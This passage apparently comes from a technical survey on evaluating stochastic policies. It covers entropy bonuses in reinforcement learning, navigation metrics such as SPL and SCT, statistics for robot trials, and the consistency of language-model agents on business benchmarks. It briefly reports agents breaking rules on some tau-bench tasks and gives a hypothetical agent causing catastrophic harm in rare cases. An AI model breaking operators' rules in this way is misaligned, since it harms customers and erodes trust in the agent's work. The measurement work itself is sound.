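A real training run has no access to another run's estimates, so QED can't measure disagreement between runs directly. It instead uses the disagreement between the two networks that SAC already trains to estimate action values. In each state, QED samples eight actions from the current policy, averages the disagreements with more weight on the larger ones, and sets the temperature in proportion to that average. The substitute is imperfect, but across the 18 tasks in the study, early disagreement within a run explained 77% of the variation in disagreement between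 runs.

Hussing and colleagues trained ten policies for each version of their algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks and ran every final policy 20 times. They added QED to a stabilised form of SAC and to MAD-SAC, which also learns from data generated by a model of the environment. The extra randomness was present during training. For the evaluation, they compared the finished policies' action probabilities in the states those policies visited.

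The divergence between training runs fell by a factor of about 100. Average performance didn't drop with a moderate setting, but with the strictest it fell by about 5% for MAD-SAC and more than 10% for SAC. Learning also took longer, because the agent kept exploring until its estimates agreed.

A lower divergence doesn't by itself show that the policies act more alike. For two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centres divided by the squared width. Making both distributions ten times as wide would therefore cut it a hundredfold without bringing the policies' typical actions any closer. The researchers also measured the distance between the policies' actions over 100 steps to check for this, and that distance dropped substantially too. On a running task, three ordinary policies started with a small hop, a walk and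 a medium-sized hop, while three QED policies all started with a wide jump.

The effect on returns was less general. The spread of returns, measured by the width of a confidence interval, fell by up to half with MAD-SAC but didn't fall with SAC, because some SAC training runs became unstable and failed.

A high fixed temperature also brought the policies closer together, but more runs failed. At the lowest divergence, average performance was about 7% below QED's. In a small demonstration, an agent learned from recorded actions that covered only one of two good options. At a temperature of 0.1 it found that option, but at 0.15 its policy was wide enough to include actions missing from the data. The policy drifted towards those actions because the network greatly overestimated their value.

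QED improves consistency across training runs, which matters to a developer who retrains a policy after each change to the reward and wants to know its effect. It doesn't make a single policy's episodes more alike. At the junction in the example, both policies now vary their route from trip to trip if they keep acting at random after training.

### Random actions that never find the reward

Designers often add an entropy bonus to help an agent discover good strategies, but random actions may never reach the reward. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from MountainCar, a version of the earlier task of rocking a car out of a valley. The agent's initial policy chose every action equally often, so its pushes mostly cancelled out, and it never received a reward in 5 million steps.

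With no reward to learn from, the agent could only maximise the entropy bonus. Its starting policy had the highest entropy, so it settled there. The researchers solved the problem by making the agent repeat each action during training for a random number of steps, ten on average, which let it build up speed. The policy it then learned had much lower entropy than the failed one.

Davey and colleagues also tried making 5% of training actions completely random, on top of the policy's own randomness. The added randomness was important for Breakout and Seaquest, two of five small video games, but slightly lowered performance on Asterix and SpaceInvaders.

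Similar limits appear in the training of language models. *SAGE* (2026) analyses a model that earns a reward r for its answer, a bonus for entropy with weight α, and a penalty with weight β for departing from a reference model. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(reference probability)^(β/(α + β)) × e^(r/(α + β))

Suppose two answers earn the same reward, but the reference model gives one 100 times the probability of the other. Without the bonus, the ratio stays at 100 to 1. With α equal to β, it falls to 10 to 1. The bonus makes the rare answer more likely, but it also makes useless rare answers more likely, because it flattens the whole distribution.

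For policies that choose a continuous action from a bell-shaped distribution, *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the bonus directly changes the distribution's width but not its centre, so only the reward can determine which way the centre should move. Its review of earlier experiments concludes that how much a bonus helps depends on the initial policy and on how the task responds to actions.

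A bonus can even fail to control the amount of randomness. *Magistral* (2025) describes training runs with the same bonus in which the model's entropy fell on mathematics alone but rose far too high on mathematics and programming together. The developers got steadier results by dropping the bonus and raising the limit on how much a single update could increase a token's probability.

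## Trials on robots and in navigation

Navigation researchers usually report a policy's success rate together with a score that combines success and efficiency. Some of the policies below learned from human demonstrations or use ready-made vision and language models instead of reinforcement learning, but the same measures apply to any frozen policy.

### Success weighted by path length

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended success weighted by path length (SPL) as the main measure of navigation. Over N test episodes,

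SPL = (1/N) × Σ S × L / max(P, L)

Here S is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, L is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and P is the length of the path the robot took. To succeed, the robot must also signal that it has arrived, because a robot that passes the goal without recognising it hasn't finished the task. An episode scores 1 for the shortest route, 0.5 for a route twice as long and 0 for a failure.

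SPL is meant to show efficiency, but an efficient, unreliable policy can have the same SPL as a reliable, wasteful one. A policy that succeeds half the time, always by the best route, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does a policy that always succeeds but takes a route twice as long as the best one. *EffiNav* (2026) proposes dividing SPL by the success rate, which gives the average efficiency of the successful episodes alone. This is 1 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second.

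Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a near-tie of this kind in *Hydra-Nav*, where they trained two versions of a model to search simulated buildings for household objects. One learned only from shortest routes to the object, and the other from routes that first visited other places, as a searching robot would. On one standard test their SPL scores were 28.7 and 27.7 out of 100, but their success rates were 47.5% and 72.9%. Dividing SPL by success rate gives efficiencies of 0.60 and 0.38. Wang and colleagues think the first version did well on path length because it went straight to nearby objects. Its successes may therefore include a larger share of easy episodes, which would exaggerate its efficiency. Comparing the two versions only on episodes where both succeeded would avoid this problem.

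*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists other faults in SPL. Turning on the spot adds nothing to the path length, so a robot can spin for a minute without lowering its score. Detours also lower the score more on short routes. An extra metre lowers it to 0.67 on a two-metre route but only to 0.95 on a 20-metre route, so SPL scores from buildings of different sizes aren't comparable. Anderson and colleagues themselves advised researchers to report additional measures, including the number of contacts with obstacles and the time and energy spent.

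### From distance to time

The shortest route isn't always the fastest, especially for a robot that has to stop at each corner to turn. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, therefore replaced distance with time:

SCT = (1/N) × Σ S × T / max(C, T)

C is the time the robot took, and T is the shortest time a robot with the same top speeds and turning ability could have taken to reach the goal. A planning program estimates T from a map the robot never sees. Yokoyama and colleagues considered reporting the average completion time instead, but that average doesn't show how much faster the robot could have been, and it rises with the size of the building.

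Two kinds of simulated robot with the same top speeds were trained with reinforcement learning. One could only drive straight or turn on the spot, while the other could also drive in curves. Both were tested on 497 episodes in buildings that neither had seen in training, and their efficiency was compared on the 87% of episodes in which every version succeeded.

| Robot | SCT | SPL |
|---|---|---|
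| Stops to turn | 71.8 | 94.9 |
| Drives in curves | 93.7 | 91.6 |

The curving robot was much faster, but SPL ranks it second because its paths were slightly longer.

The results also depended on the reward. One version rewarded progress along the shortest route, subtracted 0.01 per step and added 2.5 for arriving. The other gradually removed the reward for progress during training. With the second version, the curving robot's SCT over all episodes rose from 82.2 to 88.9 and its success rate from 93.2% to 98.8%, while the other robot's results barely changed.

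Yokoyama and colleagues explain that rewards for progress encourage short paths instead of fast ones. But without discounting, these rewards add up to almost the same total on every successful trip, the starting distance to the goal. Both reward functions then rank successful policies by their number of steps. The improvement probably came from discounting or from the course of training, so a reward function that ranks trained policies correctly can still make a fast policy hard to learn.

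They then ran each policy three times on two routes in an apartment, using a real wheeled robot. The curving policy took 48 seconds on average and the other took 74, although their paths were 7.0 and 6.8 metres long. SPL was 89 for the curving policy and 91 for the slower one, while SCT was 57 and 37. On the longer route, the slower policy's times also varied more, with a standard deviation of 14 seconds against 6, but three trials per policy are too few to establish a difference in consistency.

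Like SPL, SCT can give the same score to policies with different success rates. A policy that succeeds half the time at the fastest possible speed and one that always succeeds in twice that time both score 0.5. Like discounting, SCT also gives higher scores to policies whose arrival times vary. Suppose the fastest possible trip takes 5 steps. A policy that always takes 10 steps scores 0.5, while one that takes 5 or 15 with equal probability scores (1 + 0.33)/2 = 0.67, although both average 10 steps.

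### Counting the time a robot spends computing

Most navigation simulators pause while the policy calculates its next move, so a robot that needs 2 seconds per decision scores the same as one that needs 0.02 seconds. *RTNav* (Lee, Zhang and Chen, 2026) counts that time. It replaces the usual limit of 500 steps with a limit of 500 seconds, which is equivalent if computing takes no time.

On a set of 2,000 episodes, the success rate of BeliefMapNav, a computationally heavy system, fell from 65.5% to 27.3% when the simulator no longer paused while the system computed. The success rate of VLFM, a lighter system, fell only from 52.6% to 51.3%. BeliefMapNav therefore went from 13 percentage points ahead of VLFM to 24 points behind.

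Lee and colleagues also built a system, RTNav, that keeps moving while it processes images and plans. On another test, VLFM had a higher SPL (23.7 against 21.1), but RTNav had a higher success rate (44.6% against 38.2%) and a higher SCT (7.8 against 5.4). When they ran RTNav on two processors, its success rate was 72.2% on both and its SPL was nearly the same (31.5 and 31.4), but its SCT was 14.1 on the faster processor and 12.7 on a slower one small enough to fit on a robot.

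Wang and colleagues proposed a similar score, success weighted by operation time, which also counts both movement and computation. They trained their model to reason at length only when its search stalled. On a test with unfamiliar objects, this raised the score from 12.3 to 22.2. The success rate also rose, from 50.9% to 66.3%, so extra speed accounts for only part of the gain. The score divided by the success rate rose from 0.24 to 0.33.

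Benchmarks published in 2026 still differ in what they report. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) lists SPL as its efficiency measure. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) also reports SPL and limits each episode to 2,400 seconds, so a system that takes 5 minutes can receive the same score as one that takes 35. *ADAPT* (2026) adds a score based on the number of actions, which, unlike SPL, counts turns on the spot. *CrossTracer* (2026) weights success by both task time and path length in its trials on physical robots. *NavVerse* (2026) includes collisions and distance from obstacles.

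Separate measures can reveal differences that efficiency scores do not capture. In *I2O2I-Nav*, Shu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots on outdoor routes and recorded how much of each journey stayed within permitted areas. Two systems succeeded in 74% of episodes and had similar efficiency, with SPL scores of 69.3 and 70.2. But one kept to permitted areas for 55% of the distance and the other for 79%, a difference that could determine whether a city allows the robot on its pavements.

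Other tests use speed as a tie-breaker or a limit. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024) describes a 2024 contest in which robots in the finals drove through obstacle courses with a few centimetres of clearance. Under the rules, the team with the fastest average time would win a tie. In *ROBOGATE* (2026), a policy for robots that pick up objects passes only if it grasps successfully at least 92% of the time, never collides, drops at most 3% of objects and takes at most 10% longer than a baseline, among other conditions.

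### Equal success rates on physical robots

Simulated results may not carry over to a physical robot. In the 2022 edition of the same contest, the three teams with the best simulation scores could not complete one physical trial without a collision, according to *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022).

In physical trials, nobody can recreate exactly the same conditions twice. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) studied policies that had learned from human demonstrations to push a bowl, flip and serve a pancake, fold a T-shirt and put an energy bar on a tray. They recommend defining success in advance, matching the starting positions of objects, and alternating between policies in one session without telling the evaluator which one is running.

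One of their T-shirt policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting positions. After the laboratory was reorganised, it failed in all eight trials from the same positions. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 0.02%. A tester who ran one policy before the reorganisation and another after it could easily have attributed the difference in results to the policies.

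Kress-Gazit and colleagues use several measures in addition to the success rate. The simplest is a list of yes-or-no questions about each part of the task. One policy for a pancake task succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, but the answers showed that it had picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It first had trouble when it tried to lift the pancake onto a plate.

The robot trials also measure how smoothly the robot moves. Two successful runs of the same bowl-pushing policy counted equally toward its success rate but had very different smoothness scores. In one, the robot touched the bowl almost immediately and finished in 4 seconds. In the other, it moved back and forth above the bowl and took 15 seconds.

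A third measure uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that must hold over time. For the bowl task, the robot's hand had to stay above a certain height whenever it was touching something, so that it wouldn't scrape the table. A program gives each run a positive score if it met the requirement and a negative one if it didn't, and the size of the score shows how far the run was above or below the threshold.

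These scores can mislead because a robot that misses the bowl completely never makes contact and so meets the requirement automatically. Such runs scored about 80, while runs with contact scored close to 0. The policy that missed the bowl most often, in nine trials, therefore had many of the highest scores. The gap also depends on units, because the 80 comes from the contact sensor's scale and the scores near 0 come from a height, so averaging them would be meaningless.

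In the energy-bar task, policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and policy B in 14. If we treat every success rate as equally likely before the trials, these results give A about a 37% probability of being the better policy.

However, the two policies failed in different ways. In six of its seven failures, A either didn't grasp the bar or dropped it too early. B picked up the bar in all 20 trials, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. B also moved more smoothly. A's drops would be the bigger problem if the object were a glass bottle, but if it were a dose of medicine, B's misplacing it might go unnoticed.

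The researchers tested each policy twice from each of ten starting positions, and the two policies' failures were also distributed differently. B failed both times from three positions and never from the other seven. If starting position made no difference, the chance that six failures would fall in pairs at three positions is about 0.3%. A failed both times from two positions and once each from three others. B's failures therefore look more predictable, and a designer might avoid many of them by changing where the bar starts or adding demonstrations from those three positions. A's results vary more from the same position, which is harder to fix.

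### Stopping a comparison early

Twenty trials are far too few to tell apart policies with similar success rates. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Robot laboratories often run 10 to 60 trials.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, reduce the number in two ways. They give each trial a graded score between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks completed, and they stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running total X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with the new policy and one with the old, it updates the total:

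new X = X × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each pair affects the total. The method adjusts ξ during the test, using only earlier trials. If X reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate, the test stops and the new policy is declared better. For an α of 5%, the threshold is 20.

Suppose the new policy scores 0.3 higher in every pair and ξ is 1. Each pair multiplies the total by 1.3, so the total passes 20 after 12 pairs. But if scores can only be 0 or 1, setting ξ to 1 is too risky, because the total would drop to 0 and stay there if the new policy failed once while the old one succeeded.

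The error guarantee follows from the multiplication. If the new policy is no better on average, each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1, so the total is not expected to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the total ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. This limit holds even though the tester checks after every pair, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary test raises its false-alarm rate.

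The guarantee doesn't mean that a declared improvement has a 95% probability of being real, although the paper's formal theorem is worded that way. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 changes, of which 10 are real improvements, and the method detects all 10. On average, it may also wrongly declare up to 4.5 of the other 90 to be improvements, so about 31% of the declared improvements could be false.

Snyder and colleagues applied the method to recorded trials from an earlier study of two kinds of manipulation policy. The trials covered five tasks in simulation and five on physical robots. The table shows the total number of trials for both policies. The middle column gives the totals for STEP, the most efficient of the tested methods for success-or-failure results.

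| Setting | No early stopping | Early stopping, success or failure | Early stopping, graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Physical robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Graded scores with early stopping saved 70% of the trials in simulation and 43% on physical robots. With the same graded scores, an older early-stopping method called WSR needed 604 trials in simulation and 260 on physical robots, so N-SCORE's way of choosing ξ made little difference here. N-SCORE's choice of ξ helped more when policies were close in performance and their results varied widely. In one comparison of two reinforcement-learning algorithms on a balancing task, N-SCORE needed 267 trials per policy, compared with 677 for WSR.

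Graded scores can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy always completes five of six subtasks, for an average of 0.83. Another completes the whole task in 80% of trials and otherwise fails at the first subtask, for an average of 0.80. With enough trials, the test would rank the first policy higher, although it never completes the task.

The method also can't establish that two policies perform equally well. In the same experiments, the algorithms SAC and TD3 earned the maximum reward in every run of the balancing task, and the test reached its limit of 1,000 trials per policy without a result. When policies succeed equally often, a tester could compare another bounded score, such as time to goal divided by the time limit. Because the method compares averages, differences in spread or in CVaR need a different test.

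All these calculations assume independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a factory simulation in which each job starts from the state the previous job left. A misplaced part early in a run could cause several later failures, so the analysis has to treat the whole run as one observation or account for the dependence in some other way.

### Trials needed to see a rare failure

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten trials and a 15% failure rate, as with the door policy, that chance is about 20%. Lower failure rates take far more trials to detect.

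| True failure rate | Chance that 10 trials show no failure | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | 19 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

At five minutes each, 299 trials take about 25 hours of robot time. The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. At 95% confidence, this limit is roughly 3/n. *Physical AI* calculates more exact limits of 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. Lower confidence requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) needs about 45 episodes without a failure to show with 90% confidence that the rate is at most 5%.

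Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% takes 299 trials if none fail, or 473 if one fails. These figures assume that the number of trials was chosen in advance, so the tester can't simply extend the test after seeing a failure. Adding trials until the result looks good requires a sequential method.

Comparing two rare failure rates takes even more trials. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 trials per policy, by the same calculation that gives 356 for 60% against 70%. Two policies that each complete 50 trials without a failure could easily differ this much. The trials must also include the conditions that cause failures, since 299 deliveries with the door unlocked don't test what the robot does when it is locked. If one policy is slower, the tester should also count hours or steps, because longer trips can expose the robot to hazards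 for longer.

### Random choices among stable controllers

An agent can explore with less risk if it chooses only among actions that engineers have checked beforehand. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, tried this with a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a point and hover. At each decision, the agent picked a controller from a fixed list rather than controlling the rotors directly. The controllers differed in how strongly they corrected errors in the drone's position and movement. The researchers argued mathematically that each controller would keep these errors within a safe region.

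After training, the researchers tested four ways of choosing from the list, with 40 ten-second runs for each. The reward included penalties for position errors, tilting, effort and switching between controllers, so rewards closer to zero are better.

| Choice of controller | Average reward | Average switches per run | Largest pitch angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest-rated | −1,873 | 27 | 18.0° |
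| 10% random | −1,914 | 206 | 18.0° |
| 30% random | −2,143 | 515 | 18.3° |
| Fully random | −2,353 | 987 | 18.8° |

None of the 160 runs ended unsafely, and the largest pitch angles were almost the same. But the fully random policy earned an average reward about 26% worse than the policy that always took the highest-rated controller. The random policy also switched controllers 37 times as often, and the penalty for switching accounts for part of the difference in reward.

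This supports deciding separately which actions the agent may try during residual exploration and how often it tries them. If the list of allowed actions is well chosen, more randomness can make the flight less efficient without making it visibly more dangerous. The experiment doesn't show any benefit from exploring, because all four policies were frozen during the test. Exploring could help if the drone kept learning and its conditions changed, for example when it picked up a heavier load. But then the engineers would have to check that the controllers were still safe with that load.

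Forty runs without an unsafe ending are also weak evidence on their own. With 95% confidence, they show only that each policy's rate of unsafe endings is below about 7.2%. A policy that crashed on 5% of its flights would complete 40 flights without a crash about 13% of the time.

The mathematical argument is meant to fill that gap, but it analyses each controller separately and gives each one its own safe region. When the agent switches, the drone may be inside the old controller's region but outside the new one's. Switching between controllers that are each stable can make a system unstable if the switches come at the wrong moments, and the proof doesn't rule this out. Fully random switching may be a mild test, because the effects of many rapid switches tend to average out. A stronger test would search for the most harmful sequence of switches, and a proof that covers switching would need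 a single safe region that the drone never leaves under any controller on the list.

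## Repeated tests of language-model agents

Testers can run a language-model agent on the same task 5 or 20 times and compare the results, because they can restore a database or a set of files before every attempt. They can't return a physical robot to exactly the same situation. Agents with nearly equal average success can differ widely in how often they repeat a success.

### How a language model acts as a policy

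A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an airline's booking system. When the model writes a request to use a tool, software carries it out and adds the result to the text.

The model is therefore a stochastic policy. Every token is an action at the finest level, but testers usually count a whole tool call or message as one step. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the user's request to the agent's last message or a time limit. As in the mathematics training described earlier, the reward is usually 1 or 0, so the expected return is the success rate.

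Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *One Success Isn't Reliability* for agents that handle business requests such as refunds and insurance claims. The state includes the company's database and the facts that a simulated customer knows. The agent can't see either directly, so its policy depends on all the messages and tool results so far. Even a frozen agent can therefore explore within an episode, for example by searching for a booking another way after the first search finds nothing. But its weights don't change, so it starts the next attempt without anything it found out.

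The software picks each token partly by chance. Users can often control this randomness with a sampling temperature, which applies after training, unlike the temperature in the training objectives described earlier. The software raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. The simulated customer's wording can also vary between attempts.

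### Scoring the consistency of results

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times.

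If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Suppose two agents both succeed in 50% of attempts. One succeeds half the time on every task, while the other always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Coin-toss agent | Fixed-half agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| Outcome consistency | 0 | 1 |
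| Three successes in a row on a random task | 12.5% | 50% |
| At least one success in three attempts | 87.5% | 50% |

These scores use each agent's true success rates. With only five attempts per task, the measured p can't be exactly one half, and some tasks will show five successes or five failures by luck. The coin-toss agent would score about 0.2 on average, so a five-attempt test makes inconsistent agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

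An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a high consistency score on its own is no reason to use an agent. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 20% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.72, and another with 74.7% accuracy and a consistency of 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues still want a measure that doesn't depend on ability. They argue that developers can investigate a fixed set of failures and put safeguards around them, which is much harder when an agent fails on different tasks each time.

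The objection doesn't affect comparisons between tied agents. Expanding the square shows that, for an agent with average success a,

outcome consistency = 1 − 4a + 4 × (chance of two successes in a row)

When two agents have the same average success rate, the score ranks them by how likely they are to succeed twice in a row on a randomly chosen task.

When agents differ in average accuracy, the consistency score can understate an improvement that users would notice. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795, while its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.829. The consistency score barely rose, but by the formula above, the chance of two successes in a row rose from about 55% to 75%.

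### Actions, resources and severe failures

Two attempts can reach the same result through different sequences of actions. Rabanser and colleagues compare the mix of actions in each pair of attempts and, separately, their order. To score the order, they count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from 1. If one attempt goes search, read, book and another goes read, search, book, the mix is identical, but the order score is 0.33 because matching the sequences takes two changes across three actions. The agents in the study generally chose similar actions from one attempt to the next but varied their order.

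A third measure is based on how much the use of resources such as cost and time varies. The score is e^(−x), where x is the standard deviation of each resource divided by its mean, averaged across resources. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on τ-bench, which corresponds to a typical variation of about 17% of the mean. Most of the listed agents scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on GAIA, which corresponds to about 35% to 50%.

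The study's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well an agent copes with faulty tools and reworded requests. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

Rabanser and colleagues leave severe failures out of this average. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%, which an average would hide. They report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard limit. The safety score is

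1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

On τ-bench, a language model acting as judge found that GPT-5.5 violated rules in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale up to 1. The safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. This is higher than the model's overall reliability of 0.89, so including safety would have raised the overall score. The safety score is an average, so an agent that did the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99. An operator therefore needs to look at frequency and severity separately.

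Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Safety and the match between confidence and average success improved noticeably, but outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between attempts.

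### Near-ties among newer models

Li and colleagues ran a larger test that included newer models, with 18 models attempting 507 business tasks 20 times each. An attempt succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the required one. A few tasks also have requirements for the agent's final message. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight Kimi-K3, had almost the same average success rate.

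| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Estimated chance of 20 successes in a row | 46.9% | 17.6% |
| At least one success in 20 attempts | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| Tasks solved every time | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra had the same result in all 20 attempts on 378 of the 507 tasks, and Kimi-K3 on 99. The estimated chances of 20 successes in a row are slightly higher than the share of tasks solved every time, because Li and colleagues raise each task's success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts therefore still contributes 36%.

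Kimi-K3 is the better choice if the user can reliably recognise a success and undo everything a failed attempt did. In the benchmark, the software resets the database before each attempt, but a company can't always reverse a wrong refund. Failures can also be hard to notice. Across 12 models, 81% of failed attempts ended normally after the agent had used a tool that changes records. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests programming for business software, reports the share of tasks solved in all five attempts. It doesn't report the chance of at least one success because its intended users wouldn't keep retrying.

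Some of the variation comes from outside the models, because the simulated customer's replies were partly random and Li and colleagues counted technical errors as failures. Their results therefore measure how consistently an agent works in a slightly changing setting.

Some of the newest models are much more consistent than their predecessors. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 15.5% chance of 20 successes in a row, and Claude Opus 5 had 47.5%. GPT-5.4 had a higher average success rate (65.4%) than GPT-6 Astra, but only a 30.6% chance of 20 successes in a row. The 24-month study's conclusion that new models bring only small gains in reliability is therefore out of date for structured business tasks, though these results don't overturn it for open-ended questions like those in GAIA.

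*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) also found a large gain in consistency when a stronger model, Sol, replaced a weaker one, Luna, in agents that diagnose the causes of failures. The share of cases solved at least once in three attempts rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. One agent that used Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes over the same cases, so a single-pass comparison could easily have ranked it wrongly.

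Other recent tests still show wide variation. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in five repeats, but only 12 of them passed every time. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of three successes in a row, at 78.8%.

An agent can also be consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests decisions in multi-stage data analysis, with tasks labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's chance of succeeding on all three attempts equalled its chance of succeeding at least once, so it either succeeded every time on a given task or failed every time. For 11 of the 13 agents, there was no "divert" task that they got right on all three attempts. Retrying would have helped little, because the same failures recurred.

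### Steps and time compared with people

Researchers often measure an agent's time to goal by dividing its number of steps by the number a person needs. *OSWorld-Human*, a 2025 study of agents that operate a desktop computer, did this for 16 agents. It reports that the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, and that much of the delay came from waiting for the language model to respond.

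*UI-CUBE* (2025) quotes that range as 1.4 to 2.7. In its own tests, agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. The lower ratios for complex tasks are hard to interpret because two of the agents completed only about 10% of those tasks. These agents may have finished only the easiest ones or stopped early on the others.

Extra steps can be worth taking when an agent uses them to explore. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the web tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on hard ones. It explored each website extensively to improve its chance of success. Other agents took about as many steps as a person when they succeeded, but they tended to commit to one plan and get stuck.

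The study's efficiency score covers only successful attempts, so it makes an unreliable agent look more efficient than it is. For three of the agents, failed tasks took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on each attempt, with 10 steps per success and 20 per failure. A user who retries until it succeeds will see one failure on average before each success, so each success takes an average of 30 steps, of which the score counts only 10.

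On small tasks, newer agents have closed much of the gap with people in steps but not in time. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on individual parts of web pages. Agents that received the page as structured text or as a screenshot with numbered labels typically needed as many steps as a person. The fastest combination of model and page format still took 3.7 times as long as a person, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. A count of steps would not show this difference, just as path length did not show the slower robot's stops at corners.

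### What reinforcement learning does to variety

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of tokens from successful attempts, which concentrates the model's choices and lowers its entropy. The model then tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new solutions, so training reinforces an even narrower set. For example, if 6 of 10 successful attempts use one method and 4 use another, training reinforces the first method more often, which tends to make it even more common.

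One way to look for this loss is to sample many answers to each problem and count the problems the model solves at least once. *PRISM* (2026) did this with 64 answers per problem, before and after reinforcement learning. A model first given ordinary fine-tuning improved on mathematics but got worse in all four programming settings. A model with random noise added during both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved in three of the programming settings and declined slightly in the fourth. The loss therefore depends on the task and on the earlier training.

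Some reports of falling entropy may reflect computing errors. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose entropy collapsed as it learned to use simulated phone and web apps. After the researchers fixed problems with numerical precision, the same training method made entropy rise rapidly. The paper also notes that methods that deliberately minimise entropy can make a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in several attempts.

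The usual remedies are the entropy bonuses and reference-policy penalties described earlier. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that they limit the reward the model earns and can also make training unstable.

If a model succeeds less often on a single attempt than on at least one of many attempts, it can produce some solutions but doesn't do so every time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this second rate describes the current policy and doesn't predict or limit what the model could achieve after more training.

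### Sampling or taking the likeliest output

Setting the sampling temperature to zero can make an agent more consistent without changing its average success rate. Suppose each problem has one right and one wrong answer, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on half the problems and 40% on the other half. Sampling succeeds in 50% of attempts. Always taking the most likely answer also succeeds in 50%, because it is always right on the first half and always wrong on the second.

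The two approaches have the same average success rate but differ in the same way as the coin-toss and fixed-half agents. Sampling gives a 14% chance of three successes in a row and an 86% chance of at least one success in three attempts. Both chances are 50% when the agent always gives the most likely answer. In this example, removing the randomness makes the agent repeat its failures on every attempt but doesn't lower its average failure rate.

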